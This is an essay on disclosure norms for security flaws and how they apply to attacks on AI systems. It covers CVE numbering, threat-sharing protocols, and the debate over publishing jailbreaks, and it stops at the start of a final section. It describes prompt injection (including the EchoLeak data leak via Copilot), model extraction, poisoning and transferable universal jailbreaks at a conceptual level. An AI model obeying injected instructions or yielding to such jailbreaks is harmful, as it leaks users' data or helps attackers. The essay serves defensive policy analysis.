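# Sharing information about attacks on AI systems: disclosure norms, threat intelligence and their limits

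## How software security shares vulnerabilities and threats

Computer security depends heavily on people telling one another what has gone wrong. A researcher who finds a way to break into a product must decide whom to tell, how much and when. A company that has just suffered a break-in faces much the same decision. The software industry has built habits and institutions for making these decisions over about thirty years, and people who deal with attacks on artificial intelligence (AI) systems have largely borrowed them, although they don't fit AI perfectly.

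The information is of two kinds. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker could use to break its security, even if nobody has done so yet. Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods that helps others detect or stop them. Whoever finds a vulnerability reports it first to the vendor, the company that makes the product, because the vendor can repair it. Threat intelligence is shared with other likely victims so that they can watch for the same attacker.

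### One bug, from discovery to advisory

Suppose a researcher discovers that a popular image viewer mishandles a certain kind of damaged file, and that an attacker who carefully builds such a file can take over the computer of anyone who opens it. She could publish everything immediately or tell nobody. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, now the usual practice, she tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix is released or an agreed period has passed.

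A researcher who finds a vulnerability reports it to the vendor with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it, such as a file that runs an attacker's code when opened. If the code runs on the engineers' own machines, there is little left to dispute. The researcher and the vendor then agree on an embargo, commonly 90 days, during which both keep the vulnerability from the public.

A researcher can turn to a coordinator if the vendor does not reply, or if a dozen other vendors turn out to have built the same faulty code into their products. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated disclosures since it was founded in 1988. A coordinator finds the right person at each company, passes the report along and tries to get everyone ready to publish together. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* justifies waiting on the grounds that knowledge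 of the weakness can favour the attacker while the people who run the software have no remedy.

Once the vendor has a patch, meaning corrected code that users can install, the bug needs a common identifier. It gets a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list of known software vulnerabilities. The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit, manages the list and handles disputes, but it authorises other organisations to number bugs within their own areas. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a bug in an Apache Software Foundation project, which goes to the foundation first and to MITRE only on appeal.

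The vendor then releases the patch with a public advisory, which names the fault and the affected versions and usually gives a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Hospitals and banks read the advisory, check whether they run the program and install the patch. Attackers also read it and try to exploit the fault before the patch is installed.

The CERT Coordination Center reduces coordinated vulnerability disclosure to repeatedly asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell. The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "no one". Different parties answer these questions differently, so *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann et al., 2017) advises on what to do when the process goes wrong.

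The practice grew out of a dispute between vendors and the people who found flaws in their products. Vendors generally wanted finders to keep quiet, and many finders concluded that silence served only the vendors. They favored full disclosure, which meant publishing all the details immediately, without waiting for the vendor, and sometimes including a working attack. The mailing list Bugtraq became the best-known place to do this. *Vulnerability disclosure*, a blog post on the state of the dispute in 2000, argues that vendors will not fix their products unless forced to, and that people who run computers cannot defend themselves against flaws they don't know about. *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin that disputes the hacker group L0pht's claim to credit, traces the case for full disclosure back to at least 1992, when the programmer Wietse Venema was already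 making it.

According to *Vulnerability disclosure*, the CERT and Bugtraq positions were converging by 2000. Coordinated disclosure looks very much like a compromise between them. The vendor gets a period of secrecy, and the finder can publish when it ends, which gives the vendor a reason to hurry. CyberScoop pointed out that when the CERT guide appeared in August 2017, guidance had already come from the US Justice Department and from a process under the Commerce Department. Governments have since imposed requirements as well. Cattell and colleagues list disclosure requirements for US civilian agencies, for makers of medical devices and, under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, for software manufacturers generally.

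### Sharing news of an attack

Suppose criminals found the image-viewer bug before the researcher did and used it to break into a bank. The bank's security staff have traces of the intruders, which a vulnerability report does not contain. The staff may have the network address from which the criminals controlled the infected machines, or the digital fingerprint of the malicious file. A concrete trace that others can search for is called an indicator of compromise. A second bank can search its own records for it in minutes and learn whether the same criminals have broken in there too.

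Indicators are easy to use but go stale quickly, because an attacker can rent a new address or change a file slightly to give it a new fingerprint. Defenders therefore also exchange descriptions of how a group gets in, what it does next, and how it carries the data out. These methods are harder to change than an address or a file, so the descriptions stay useful for longer. They also take more work to use, since an analyst has to turn them into something a monitoring system can recognise.

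A bank that has been attacked has reasons to keep the details to itself. Customers may leave, regulators may ask questions, and the firms that would benefit most from a warning are its competitors. An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is meant to make sharing acceptable despite these concerns. Through it, organisations in one sector share threat intelligence on terms they know in advance. A member reports what it has seen, the centre circulates the useful part, and the member can expect similar warnings when other firms are attacked. The ISAC for financial services is FS-ISAC.

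Members use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of four labels, to show how widely recipients may share information. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, maintains the standard. Version 2.0 became authoritative in August 2022 (FIRST, 2022).

Under FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*, a source uses RED, the most restrictive label, when misuse of the information could damage somebody's privacy, reputation or operations, and must name the only audience allowed to receive it. AMBER lets recipients share the information with colleagues and clients who need to know, while AMBER+STRICT keeps it inside the recipient's own organisation. GREEN permits sharing within a community but not through public channels. According to *Traffic Light Protocol*, an anonymous set of notes on the rules, "community" means the whole cybersecurity community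 unless the source defines it otherwise. CLEAR information may be shared with anyone.

In *On Nov. 1, CISA Upgrades to Traffic Light Protocol 2.0*, Tom Millar of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attributes the protocol's effectiveness to its simplicity. He co-chairs the FIRST group in charge of the protocol, so he is not a neutral judge, but the claim is plausible. An analyst in the middle of an incident can pick one of four labels without calling a lawyer. However, a label does not physically stop anyone from forwarding a message. FS-ISAC writes the protocol into its operating rules, and beyond such rules the main deterrent is that a careless member may be told less next time.

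### The families of attack on machine learning

An adversarial machine-learning attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning system misbehave, leak information or fail through its inputs, training data or interface. Breaking into an AI company's servers with a stolen password is not such an attack, and the ordinary security process covers it. The standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. NIST's web page for the report lists small corrections since then but no later edition.

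Evasion alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks used by several US state agencies, some by people wearing masks. Real attackers do not need sophisticated methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe an analysis of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector could not classify with confidence. It found 100 deliberate evasions, made with simple image edits and none of the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

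In a poisoning attack, attackers plant harmful examples in the data a model learns from. The NIST taxonomy includes an incident in which they did this through a popular platform that defenders used to share virus samples. The attackers submitted slightly varied samples of a ransomware family, which caused VirusTotal, a threat-intelligence service, to misclassify that ransomware.

Extraction attacks recover training data or parts of a model by querying the model. NIST classifies these as privacy attacks, along with techniques that only determine whether a particular record was in the training data.

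Generative systems such as chatbots brought further families of attack. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them against its user's interest. (NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection and uses "prompt injection" more broadly.) This works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce outputs that its safeguards are meant to block, and it is universal if it works across a wide range of harmful requests. An important difference for disclosure is that the user is typically the victim of a prompt injection but the attacker in a jailbreak.

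### Four properties that fit the process badly

Attacks on AI models succeed at some rate, whereas the damaged image file either took over the computer or did not. Cattell and colleagues observe that a model has no distinct exploited and unexploited states. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed message is close to useless, while a report of an easy and repeatable way past the filter is valuable. Many reports fall between the two. According to Vassilev and colleagues, some language models reveal email addresses at rates above 8%, sometimes with the wrong owner attached. It is unclear whether that is a vulnerability, and at what rate it would stop being one. A vendor that tries a reported attack ten times and sees it fail may have a sound product or may have been lucky. Cattell and colleagues also foresee that a vendor could use statistical arguments that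 nobody outside the company can check to dismiss a valid report.

A vulnerability in an AI model comes from its training, and there may be no clean patch. An engineer can fix an image viewer by rewriting the faulty lines, but fixing a model may require retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. It is also hard to be sure that a fix will work. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how one group of researchers got around 13 published defences against evasion. The nearest thing to a quick patch is to put filters around the model, which does not require retraining. But attackers can target the filters too, and a filter built on a similar model may have the same weaknesses.

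A company that hosts its own model has the advantage of being able to change it for every user at once. However, Cattell and colleagues note that users often cannot tell which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce the original problem after the change. Outsiders then have no good way to confirm what the company fixed.

An attack made for one vendor's model often works on other vendors' models too, apparently because models that learn similar tasks learn similar boundaries between one answer and another. Whether an attack transfers depends on how susceptible the target is and on which model the attacker developed it on. Transfer happens often enough that an attacker can develop an attack on a model whose workings are open to inspection and then use it against a closed commercial one.

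A jailbreak that works on several developers' models is roughly like a bug in a shared software component, which can affect many vendors at once. Coordinators such as CERT/CC have long experience with such bugs. Each software vendor can look up whether its product contains the component, but an AI developer can only find out whether a jailbreak found on a rival's model works on its own by trying it, which requires someone to share the attack.

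Finally, nobody can recall published model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Some developers post them openly, and anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep it, whatever the developer releases later. Old versions of ordinary software also stay in use, but someone with an unpatched image viewer is a potential victim and so has good reason to update. Someone who wants a model for its weak safeguards will prefer the old version, and can even train it further until it stops refusing requests. So even if a jailbreak for such a model is embargoed until a patch is ready, the patch will not reach the people it is meant to stop. Prompt injection is different, because people who build products on an open model would want a repaired version, if the developer can produce one.

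## Vulnerability numbers for AI products

AI products have received CVE numbers since at least 2020. The CVE system handles some of their weaknesses about as well as it handles bugs in ordinary software, but for others it is hard to say what a number would refer to.

### Proofpoint's email filter

Proofpoint sells a filter that uses machine learning to score incoming email. The filter also wrote its scores into the headers, the technical lines sent with each message. Anyone who collected enough of these emails could use them and their scores to train a copy of Proofpoint's model, which is known as extraction. An attacker could then study the copy to learn what earns a good score, and write malicious emails that evade the filter.

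Positive Technologies' *PT-2020-10610* (2020), an entry in the security company's database, credits Nick Landers and one other person with discovering the weakness now numbered CVE-2019-20634. The US National Vulnerability Database's entry, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), dates from 30 March 2020 and links to slides from the 2019 DerbyCon hacker conference, so the weakness was probably public for months before it had a number. The entry also links to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI.

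Most of the case fits the CVE system well. It involves one product with one owner, and the record can name the affected versions, those up to 8 September 2019. An obvious partial remedy is for the vendor to stop showing its model's scores to outsiders. Copies that attackers had already trained would presumably stay useful until Proofpoint's model had changed enough to behave differently from them.

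The labels fit less well. NVD files the weakness under "Incorrect Comparison", which poorly describes a model whose outputs reveal its judgements. The category comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists types of weakness, whereas CVE lists individual ones. The severity score also misses part of the problem. CVSS combines how easy an attack is with how much it damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. According to Positive Technologies, this weakness causes a partial loss of confidentiality and no damage to the other two, so the score counts the leaked information but not the malicious emails that the leak helps to deliver. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the score as 3.7 ("low") under version 3 of CVSS and 4.3 ("medium") under version 2. Based on these scores, a security team with many patches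 waiting would reasonably leave this one for later.

The leak is probably also why the case is eligible for a CVE number under the current rules. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) advise against treating a way past a detector as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. The rule is sensible, but if the researchers had found only a style of email that got past Proofpoint's model, without the leak, their finding might not have qualified for a number.

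### A warning about neural networks in general

Eleven days before the Proofpoint entry appeared, CERT/CC published a note on a much broader weakness, which affects any neural network trained by gradient descent. This standard training method adjusts the network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. CERT/CC calls the weakness "a vulnerability in the algorithm" and warns that an attacker who can interact with such a system can always fool it. The note is numbered VU#425163 in CERT/CC's own series and lists no CVE number.

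The note defines the weakness formally. Training chooses parameters θ to make the expected loss small, where the loss measures how wrong the network's answers are. If the trained network f gives an input x the label y, it is possible to find another input x′, less than some small distance ε from x, to which f gives an arbitrarily different label y′. The expected loss is an average over typical inputs, so a network can do very well on it and still mislabel inputs very close to the ones it gets right. Ordinary testing will rarely find these inputs, but an attacker searches for them deliberately.

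CERT/CC's examples include audio clips that a speech recogniser transcribes as whatever the attacker chooses, and eyeglass frames that make a face-recognition system identify the wrong person. In a March 2019 demonstration, stickers on a closed road caused Tesla's Autopilot to change lanes. The known attacks took from seconds to weeks of computing time on ordinary hardware.

A company selling face-recognition locks would learn from this note that its product is very likely affected, but little else. It has no faulty line of code to correct and no earlier version to go back to. It can follow CERT/CC's recommendations to train the network on deliberately altered examples and surround it with other protections. These measures make attacks considerably harder but, according to the note, guarantee nothing. Any threshold for declaring VU#425163 fixed would be arbitrary, and the next attack might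 undo the fix.

CERT/CC notified no vendors, on the grounds that the advisory was generic. Customers could not easily tell whether they were affected, because vendors tend not to disclose which algorithms they use. The page displays a CVSS base score of 0 because the severity metrics are blank, not because anyone judged the weakness harmless. Software that sorts advisories by score would still put this one at the bottom.

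Giving the weakness described in VU#425163 a CVE number would not have helped much. Under the CVE Program's current rules, products that are vulnerable because of shared code get one number, and products that don't share the code should get separate numbers. Two networks trained by different companies on different data have no faulty code in common, so VU#425163 would need a separate number for every vulnerable network in every product. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) considers, as a thought experiment, what would happen if machine-learning flaws did receive identifiers. A number would at least give people who run these systems a reason to read about research they would otherwise never see. But it would identify a property of a technique, which no single company can fix.

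### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can answer questions using a user's emails and files. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could use Copilot to take information from an organisation without anyone there clicking on anything. Aim named the attack, a prompt injection, EchoLeak. In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, the researchers describe this as a privilege problem, because an email from a stranger should not be able to reach data the stranger has no right to see.

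Microsoft treated EchoLeak like an ordinary security bug. It assigned the number CVE-2025-32711 and described the weakness as "AI command injection". The CVSS severity score was 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft had already installed the fix on its own servers when the advisory came out in June 2025, and that customers didn't need to do anything.

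The repair took nearly five months, longer than the usual 90-day embargo, and Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, considered that very long for something like this. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft first tried to block the attack's routes through its applications, but this failed because the AI behaved unpredictably and left so many routes open. Microsoft reportedly had a fix ready in April, but its engineers found more vulnerabilities in May, which delayed the release again.

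For years, weaknesses that customers could do nothing about usually had no public number. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that a rule added in 2019 allowed numbers for cloud weaknesses that needed action from customers or others in the industry, and that Microsoft assigned them when it wanted to tell people to act. EchoLeak probably would not have qualified. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) then introduced a class of numbers for cloud services, which, according to SecurityWeek, cover flaws that require no action from users. Customers who don't want to read about these flaws can filter them out.

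OpenAI has chosen differently. Under its assignment policy of November 2025, it will generally not reserve a CVE number for issues on its own servers, but will generally number weaknesses in software it distributes (OpenAI, 2025). If Aim had found the same weakness in ChatGPT, the public list might well not include it. Whether a serious prompt injection gets a number therefore depends partly on which company's product it affects.

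EchoLeak's record, CVE-2025-32711, also contains less information than most. The copy held by GCVE, a vulnerability database, gives the affected version of Copilot as a dash. By contrast, CVE-2024-3303 covers a prompt injection vulnerability in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects that many companies install on their own machines. An attacker could use it to read the contents of a private issue, GitLab's term for a logged task or bug. The entry at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the fixed version for each of three release lines (17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2), so an administrator can check the installed version and know whether to update. A Copilot customer who reads EchoLeak's record learns only that there was a hole and that Microsoft has closed it. The record does nothing to speed up the repair, but it is still useful, mainly because it publicly documents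 how serious the hole was and lets outsiders ask why it stayed open so long.

### What gets a number and what does not

The Proofpoint, Copilot and GitLab weaknesses were each in a product with an owner, and each let an attacker cross a boundary that the owner was supposed to maintain. A fix helps, but the CVE rules don't require one. Vendors and others who assign numbers should do so "whether or not a Fix is available", and they may not refuse a number solely because the product is AI. On paper, the criteria are fairly broad, since the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability includes anything that allows the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", wording that it shares with CERT/CC's definition.

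A jailbreak gets a user help that the developer's policy forbids, such as help with malware, but it is debatable whether this counts as such a violation. OpenAI treats it as a safety issue rather than a security issue. Its assignment policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses and sends them to separate channels. This is partly reasonable, since a user who jailbreaks a chatbot doesn't thereby read anyone else's data or take over OpenAI's servers. The rule about detectors also supports this position if one thinks of a model's safeguards as a filter for harmful requests. But the vendor chooses where to draw the line between safety and security, and this choice conveniently keeps the weaknesses that an AI developer has most trouble fixing off the public list.

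If a weakness is already public and the vendor declines to assign it a CVE number, or fails to reply within 72 hours, a supervising body within the CVE Program must decide for itself whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must direct another organisation to assign the number. A researcher with a published jailbreak could try this route, but she would have to persuade the supervising body that the jailbreak has a security impact, because the rules advise against counting behaviour without one as a vulnerability.

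That requirement excludes biased outputs more firmly. A model that screens job applications and marks down everyone from a certain district does harm without an attacker or any breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Cattell and colleagues propose a separate process, coordinated flaw disclosure, largely because CVE's definition leaves out such problems.

It is harder to decide how to number weaknesses in a base model that other companies build into their own products. If the model counted as shared code, a single number would cover everything built on it. But companies often train a base model further before they sell it, which may remove the weakness. Some will also have added a filter that happens to block the attack. If an entry listed the base model, the makers of these products would know to check them, but their customers could not tell from the entry whether they were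 safe.

### Whether the existing system is enough

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the most detailed case for leaving the system as it is. NVIDIA proposes two tests for giving a model a number: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a number would help users find and repair it. The company thinks models almost never meet either test. It argues that a model that an attacker fools or copies is doing what its parameters make it do, and that the fault lies with the application that exposed it without proper controls. It compares the model to a database. If a website passes a stranger's commands straight to its database, people blame the website, because the database worked as intended.

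The second test is a good one, and VU#425163 clearly fails it. The analogy is weaker, because programmers can reliably separate a stranger's text from the commands they send to a database, but nobody has an equally reliable way to separate instructions from data inside a language model. Telling the application's maker to fix the problem doesn't give it the means to do so, as Microsoft's failed first attempts on EchoLeak suggest. NVIDIA also publishes models itself, so it has some interest in who gets blamed.

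NVIDIA allows one exception, for models that someone has deliberately poisoned so that they misbehave on a hidden signal. Users can identify a poisoned file of weights and remove it. If one such file can have a number, then models are the kind of thing that can be numbered, and the disagreement is about when an entry would be useful.

The CVE Program seems to lean towards NVIDIA's view. In January 2025 the CVE Board (2025) heard that a working group was still trying to clarify the Program's position on AI. By October the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products. It covered prompt injection and model deserialization bugs, in which loading a model file can run an attacker's code. The group told the Board that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. Board members asked for a more precise distinction between vulnerabilities,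 weaknesses and exploits, and discussed whether to publish the result as a white paper or a blog post.

In 2026 the Program has been dealing with a different problem, because AI systems have become very good at finding bugs in other people's software. More than 700 people registered for a forum on this that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July, and participants described a flood of reports, many of them duplicates or wrong. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Program had given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to number bugs that their models find in certain software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets a six-month trial and requires a human to validate the findings. The pilot does not change how weaknesses in the companies' own models are numbered.

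The existing system is worst at scoring. CVSS has a field for how complex an attack is but none for how often it works, so a prompt injection that succeeds once in fifty attempts can score the same as one that succeeds every time. CVSS handles jailbreaks even worse. A weakness with no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability scores 0, however easy the attack. On a strict reading, a jailbreak that gives a stranger working instructions for a weapon scores 0, because the harm is to people outside the system.

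The pilot recommends adding an analysis under Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces the single number with a few questions about how urgently to act. For the GitLab weakness, CISA recorded that there was no known exploitation, that attackers could not automate the attack, and that the technical impact was total. Those answers are more useful to an administrator than a score alone. But the Program recommends SSVC to cope with the volume of reports, and the questions still assume that somebody has broken into a system. Jailbreaks have a separate scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity.

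Critics of the present arrangement mostly complain that AI weaknesses lack a common language. Keller, in *No CVE, no problem?*, argues that without an agreed standard, reporting is inconsistent and repairs are uneven. He works for Zafran, which sells security software, but his complaint is fair, though incomplete. The old system already provides part of the answer. In 2024 CWE added a category for prompt injection. According to the entry's history at CIRCL (2024), Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it in June, and an AI working group contributed in September. A general weakness like the one in VU#425163 belongs on a list like CWE, where nobody expects a patch.

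Naming a weakness doesn't by itself get it fixed. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, points out that the attack on Copilot was an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen other products. Microsoft still shipped a product that was vulnerable to it, even though the industry knew the pattern well. The problem is worse with jailbreaks, because a developer may never hear about an attack found on another developer's model.

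Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) therefore proposes a central body that would receive standard reports of AI flaws and pass them to every affected developer and supplier. CERT/CC already does similar coordination. In *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*, it says it drew up a list of difficulties for internet-connected devices after a study in 2014 and 2015, and later recognised that many of them also apply to AI.

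A completely separate system would have to rebuild CERT/CC's contacts with vendors, and its designers have little experience to go on. Sven Cattell calls his proposals the minimum changes needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning, and he admits in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that they were largely untested when he wrote them. It seems better to keep CVE for products, accept that it will never hold most jailbreaks, and build the missing part onto existing coordinators. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes FLARE-AI, a service for reporting AI flaws that takes roughly this approach and feeds its reports into CERT/CC's disclosure system.

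## Publishing a working attack, and the arguments on both sides

In July 2023 six researchers published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which described an attack that got commercial chatbots to answer requests their developers had trained them to refuse. The researchers developed the attack on small models that anyone can download, and found that it also worked on models whose workings they could not see. They tried it on 388 harmful requests and counted a success if any of several versions of the attack worked. By that count it succeeded 86.6% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude 2, all now long out of date. The researchers also gave their reasons for what they chose to release.

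Before publishing, the researchers, two of whom worked at Google DeepMind, shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The six then released the paper, which explains how the attack works, along with code that generates new attacks and the harmful requests they had used for testing. They cut detailed dangerous instructions from the chatbots' answers, and The New York Times (2023) reported that they disclosed some of their attack prompts but withheld others to limit misuse. Since the code was public, withholding prompts hindered only people who could not run it. Even that protection weakened in August 2024, when Zou, Wang and colleagues announced a faster version that was easier to use on their code page, *LLM Attacks*.

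Zou and colleagues thought it important to disclose the research "in full" despite the risks. They argued that the techniques were simple, that similar ones had already been published, and that any dedicated team would have found them. Because hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating, they judged the extra harm to be small "for the time being", but they expected the risk to grow as language models began to act autonomously. They also conceded that it was unclear whether anyone could adequately fix the underlying problem.

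According to WIRED, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each blocked the attacks that appeared in the paper but had not found a general way to block such attacks. Zico Kolter, one of the paper's authors, sent the magazine new ones that worked. According to TechRadar's *AI chatbots like ChatGPT could be security nightmares*, OpenAI and Google replied that they were still working on the weaknesses. On 27 July Willison (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, described running a published prompt against ChatGPT through his own software, and it worked as the paper had said. Either OpenAI had not yet blocked that prompt, or the block did not cover the way he reached the model.

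Some researchers now want to publish much less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that posting a powerful jailbreak openly is unsafe, because bad actors could use it to extract dangerous information before the developer fixes it. They would let researchers publish a high-level account after the fix, but the full prompts would stay confidential. Neither speaks for a developer. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release.

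Practice remains mixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers still choose to publish on X. When Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 were current, the security firm HiddenLayer published a write-up of a jailbreak technique. Tangermann's *Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI* reports that it worked on nearly every major model. The stakes have risen since 2023. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a recent universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Zou and colleagues said that publishing their attack did little extra harm, but it would be hard to say the same of this one.

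### The case for publishing

Defenders cannot prepare for an attack they have never heard of. With language models, they often need examples of the attack to train the model against it. One objection to publishing is that only the developer can retrain a commercial model, so the researcher could send the examples only to the developer.

Whether that is enough depends on what outsiders can contribute. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) asked when computer-security experts are right that there is no security through obscurity, and when soldiers are right that loose lips sink ships. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) summarise his answer in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Flaws in open-source software are hard to keep secret, and programmers who know about them improve the code, but an army that published a map of its land mines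 would learn very little from the public in return.

Swire saw no necessary difference between computer security and physical security. Aitel (2004), who worked in computer security, told him that this was simply wrong, because people notice a stolen chair but may not know that someone has broken into their computer. If Aitel is right, keeping a weakness secret is riskier with computers, since criminals can exploit it for a long time before anyone notices. A closed AI model falls somewhere between Swire's two cases, because outsiders can't rewrite it as they could an open-source program, but they can invent defences that its developer later adopts.

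Zou and colleagues leaned heavily on a different claim, that attackers would find the technique anyway. Eric Rescorla examined this claim for ordinary software. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compared two ways in which a bug can come to light. If a well-meaning researcher finds it, the vendor publishes the bug and the fix together, and criminals attack machines whose owners have not yet installed the fix. Call the cost of those break-ins C_pub. If a criminal finds the bug first, there is also a period of private exploitation beforehand, which costs C_priv. A researcher who keeps quiet causes no break-ins unless somebody else finds the bug. Suppose that anyone who does so is a criminal, and let p be the probability that it happens. Then disclosure lowers the expected cost only if

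p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If private exploitation does half as much damage as public exploitation, for example, p has to be more than two-thirds.

Rescorla estimated p from a public database of vulnerabilities. If researchers were using up the supply of bugs in a program, they should find fewer as it aged, but he saw little sign of a decline. Even on assumptions that favoured disclosure, he put the half-life of a vulnerability at two and a half years in one place and about three and a half in another. His data were also consistent with a supply that wasn't shrinking at all, in which case p would be close to zero.

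Suppose instead that somebody eventually rediscovers every bug. Most people would still rather suffer a break-in later than now, so Rescorla discounted future damage. At a discount rate of 3% a year, discovery by criminals would have to be at least 12% worse than discovery by researchers for disclosure to be worthwhile. At 12% a year, it would have to be about 52% worse. He thought this unlikely, partly because, by one estimate, criminals' secrets become known after about a month.

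Other security people thought Rescorla's estimate of p, the probability that someone else will rediscover a bug, was far too low. On the Bugtraq mailing list, Cramer (2004) objected to the way Rescorla derived it from a large number of bugs and a small number of discoveries. Thor Lancelot Simon said that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004), replying to Simon in a mailing-list thread also called *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, accepted that rediscovery was an open question and needed more study.

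Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. With so many available, a criminal is unlikely to find the same one as a given researcher, so the argument that "attackers will find it anyway" is probably false for most individual jailbreaks. On Rescorla's reasoning, this favours silence. But a competent criminal can find another jailbreak, so publishing a single one helps them less than it seems to, and fixing it hinders them less.

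Rescorla's calculation also counts only break-ins. Ariel Waissbein of Core Security argued, in an exchange with Rescorla (2004) in the same thread, that the real benefit comes later, when the field learns from its mistakes, builds a theory around them and finds conclusive solutions. This is a much better argument for publishing a new kind of attack than for publishing the hundredth example of an old one. Kolter told WIRED that the 2023 attack was something like a buffer overflow, which is a whole class of programming error. If so, publishing the paper could lead to the benefit Waissbein described.

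Finders have long suspected that vendors fix only the vulnerabilities that embarrass them. Rescorla knew of no good data for this. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) later supplied some in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, a security website. They found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe vulnerabilities faster, and responded more slowly to vulnerabilities that CERT/CC had not handled.

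The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, replotted the group's figures for 2001 to 2003 and suggested that they fit poorly with the popular belief that publicity makes vendors act faster. But a simple plot cannot separate the effect of publicity from those of severity and CERT/CC's involvement, both of which Arora and colleagues found to matter. Their estimate is probably the better guide, though it would be unwise to rely on the exact numbers.

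It is also doubtful how far the finding applies to AI. Getting a patch 29 days sooner helps if the patch fixes the vulnerability, but in 2023 the companies' quick response was to block the published examples. A developer under pressure from the press has a strong reason to block those examples, because journalists will try them, and less reason to fix the underlying weakness, which takes longer.

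Other researchers should also be able to check a claimed attack, because success rates for AI attacks depend heavily on how one counts. The 86.6% success rate for GPT-3.5 came from allowing the attack several tries at each request, whereas one short prompt used alone succeeded 47.4% of the time. For Google's PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues looked at eight answers to each request and counted a success if any was harmful. Readers can judge such choices properly only if they can repeat the test.

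On a commercial model, though, researchers may not be able to repeat the test for long. The authors expected their examples to stop working once the companies knew about them. Researchers can keep repeating the test on open models because everyone can keep the same copy, but for the same reason no developer can repair those copies. Published code is therefore most useful to researchers on the models that are hardest to protect.

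Developers advertise their safeguards, and the public has an interest in knowing whether they work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that confidentiality agreements keep the public and policymakers from seeing how large the risk of misuse is and how quickly developers respond. They propose publishing statistics on how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long fixes take. People could learn most of what they want to know from these statistics, without needing a working prompt.

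A company can dispute a statistic that nobody outside can check, and security may not be its only reason for doing so. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* separates the security motive for secrecy from the competitive one. A developer that wants a jailbreak kept quiet will usually have both motives, which is a much stronger reason to let an independent body see the evidence than to publish the prompt.

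### The case against publishing

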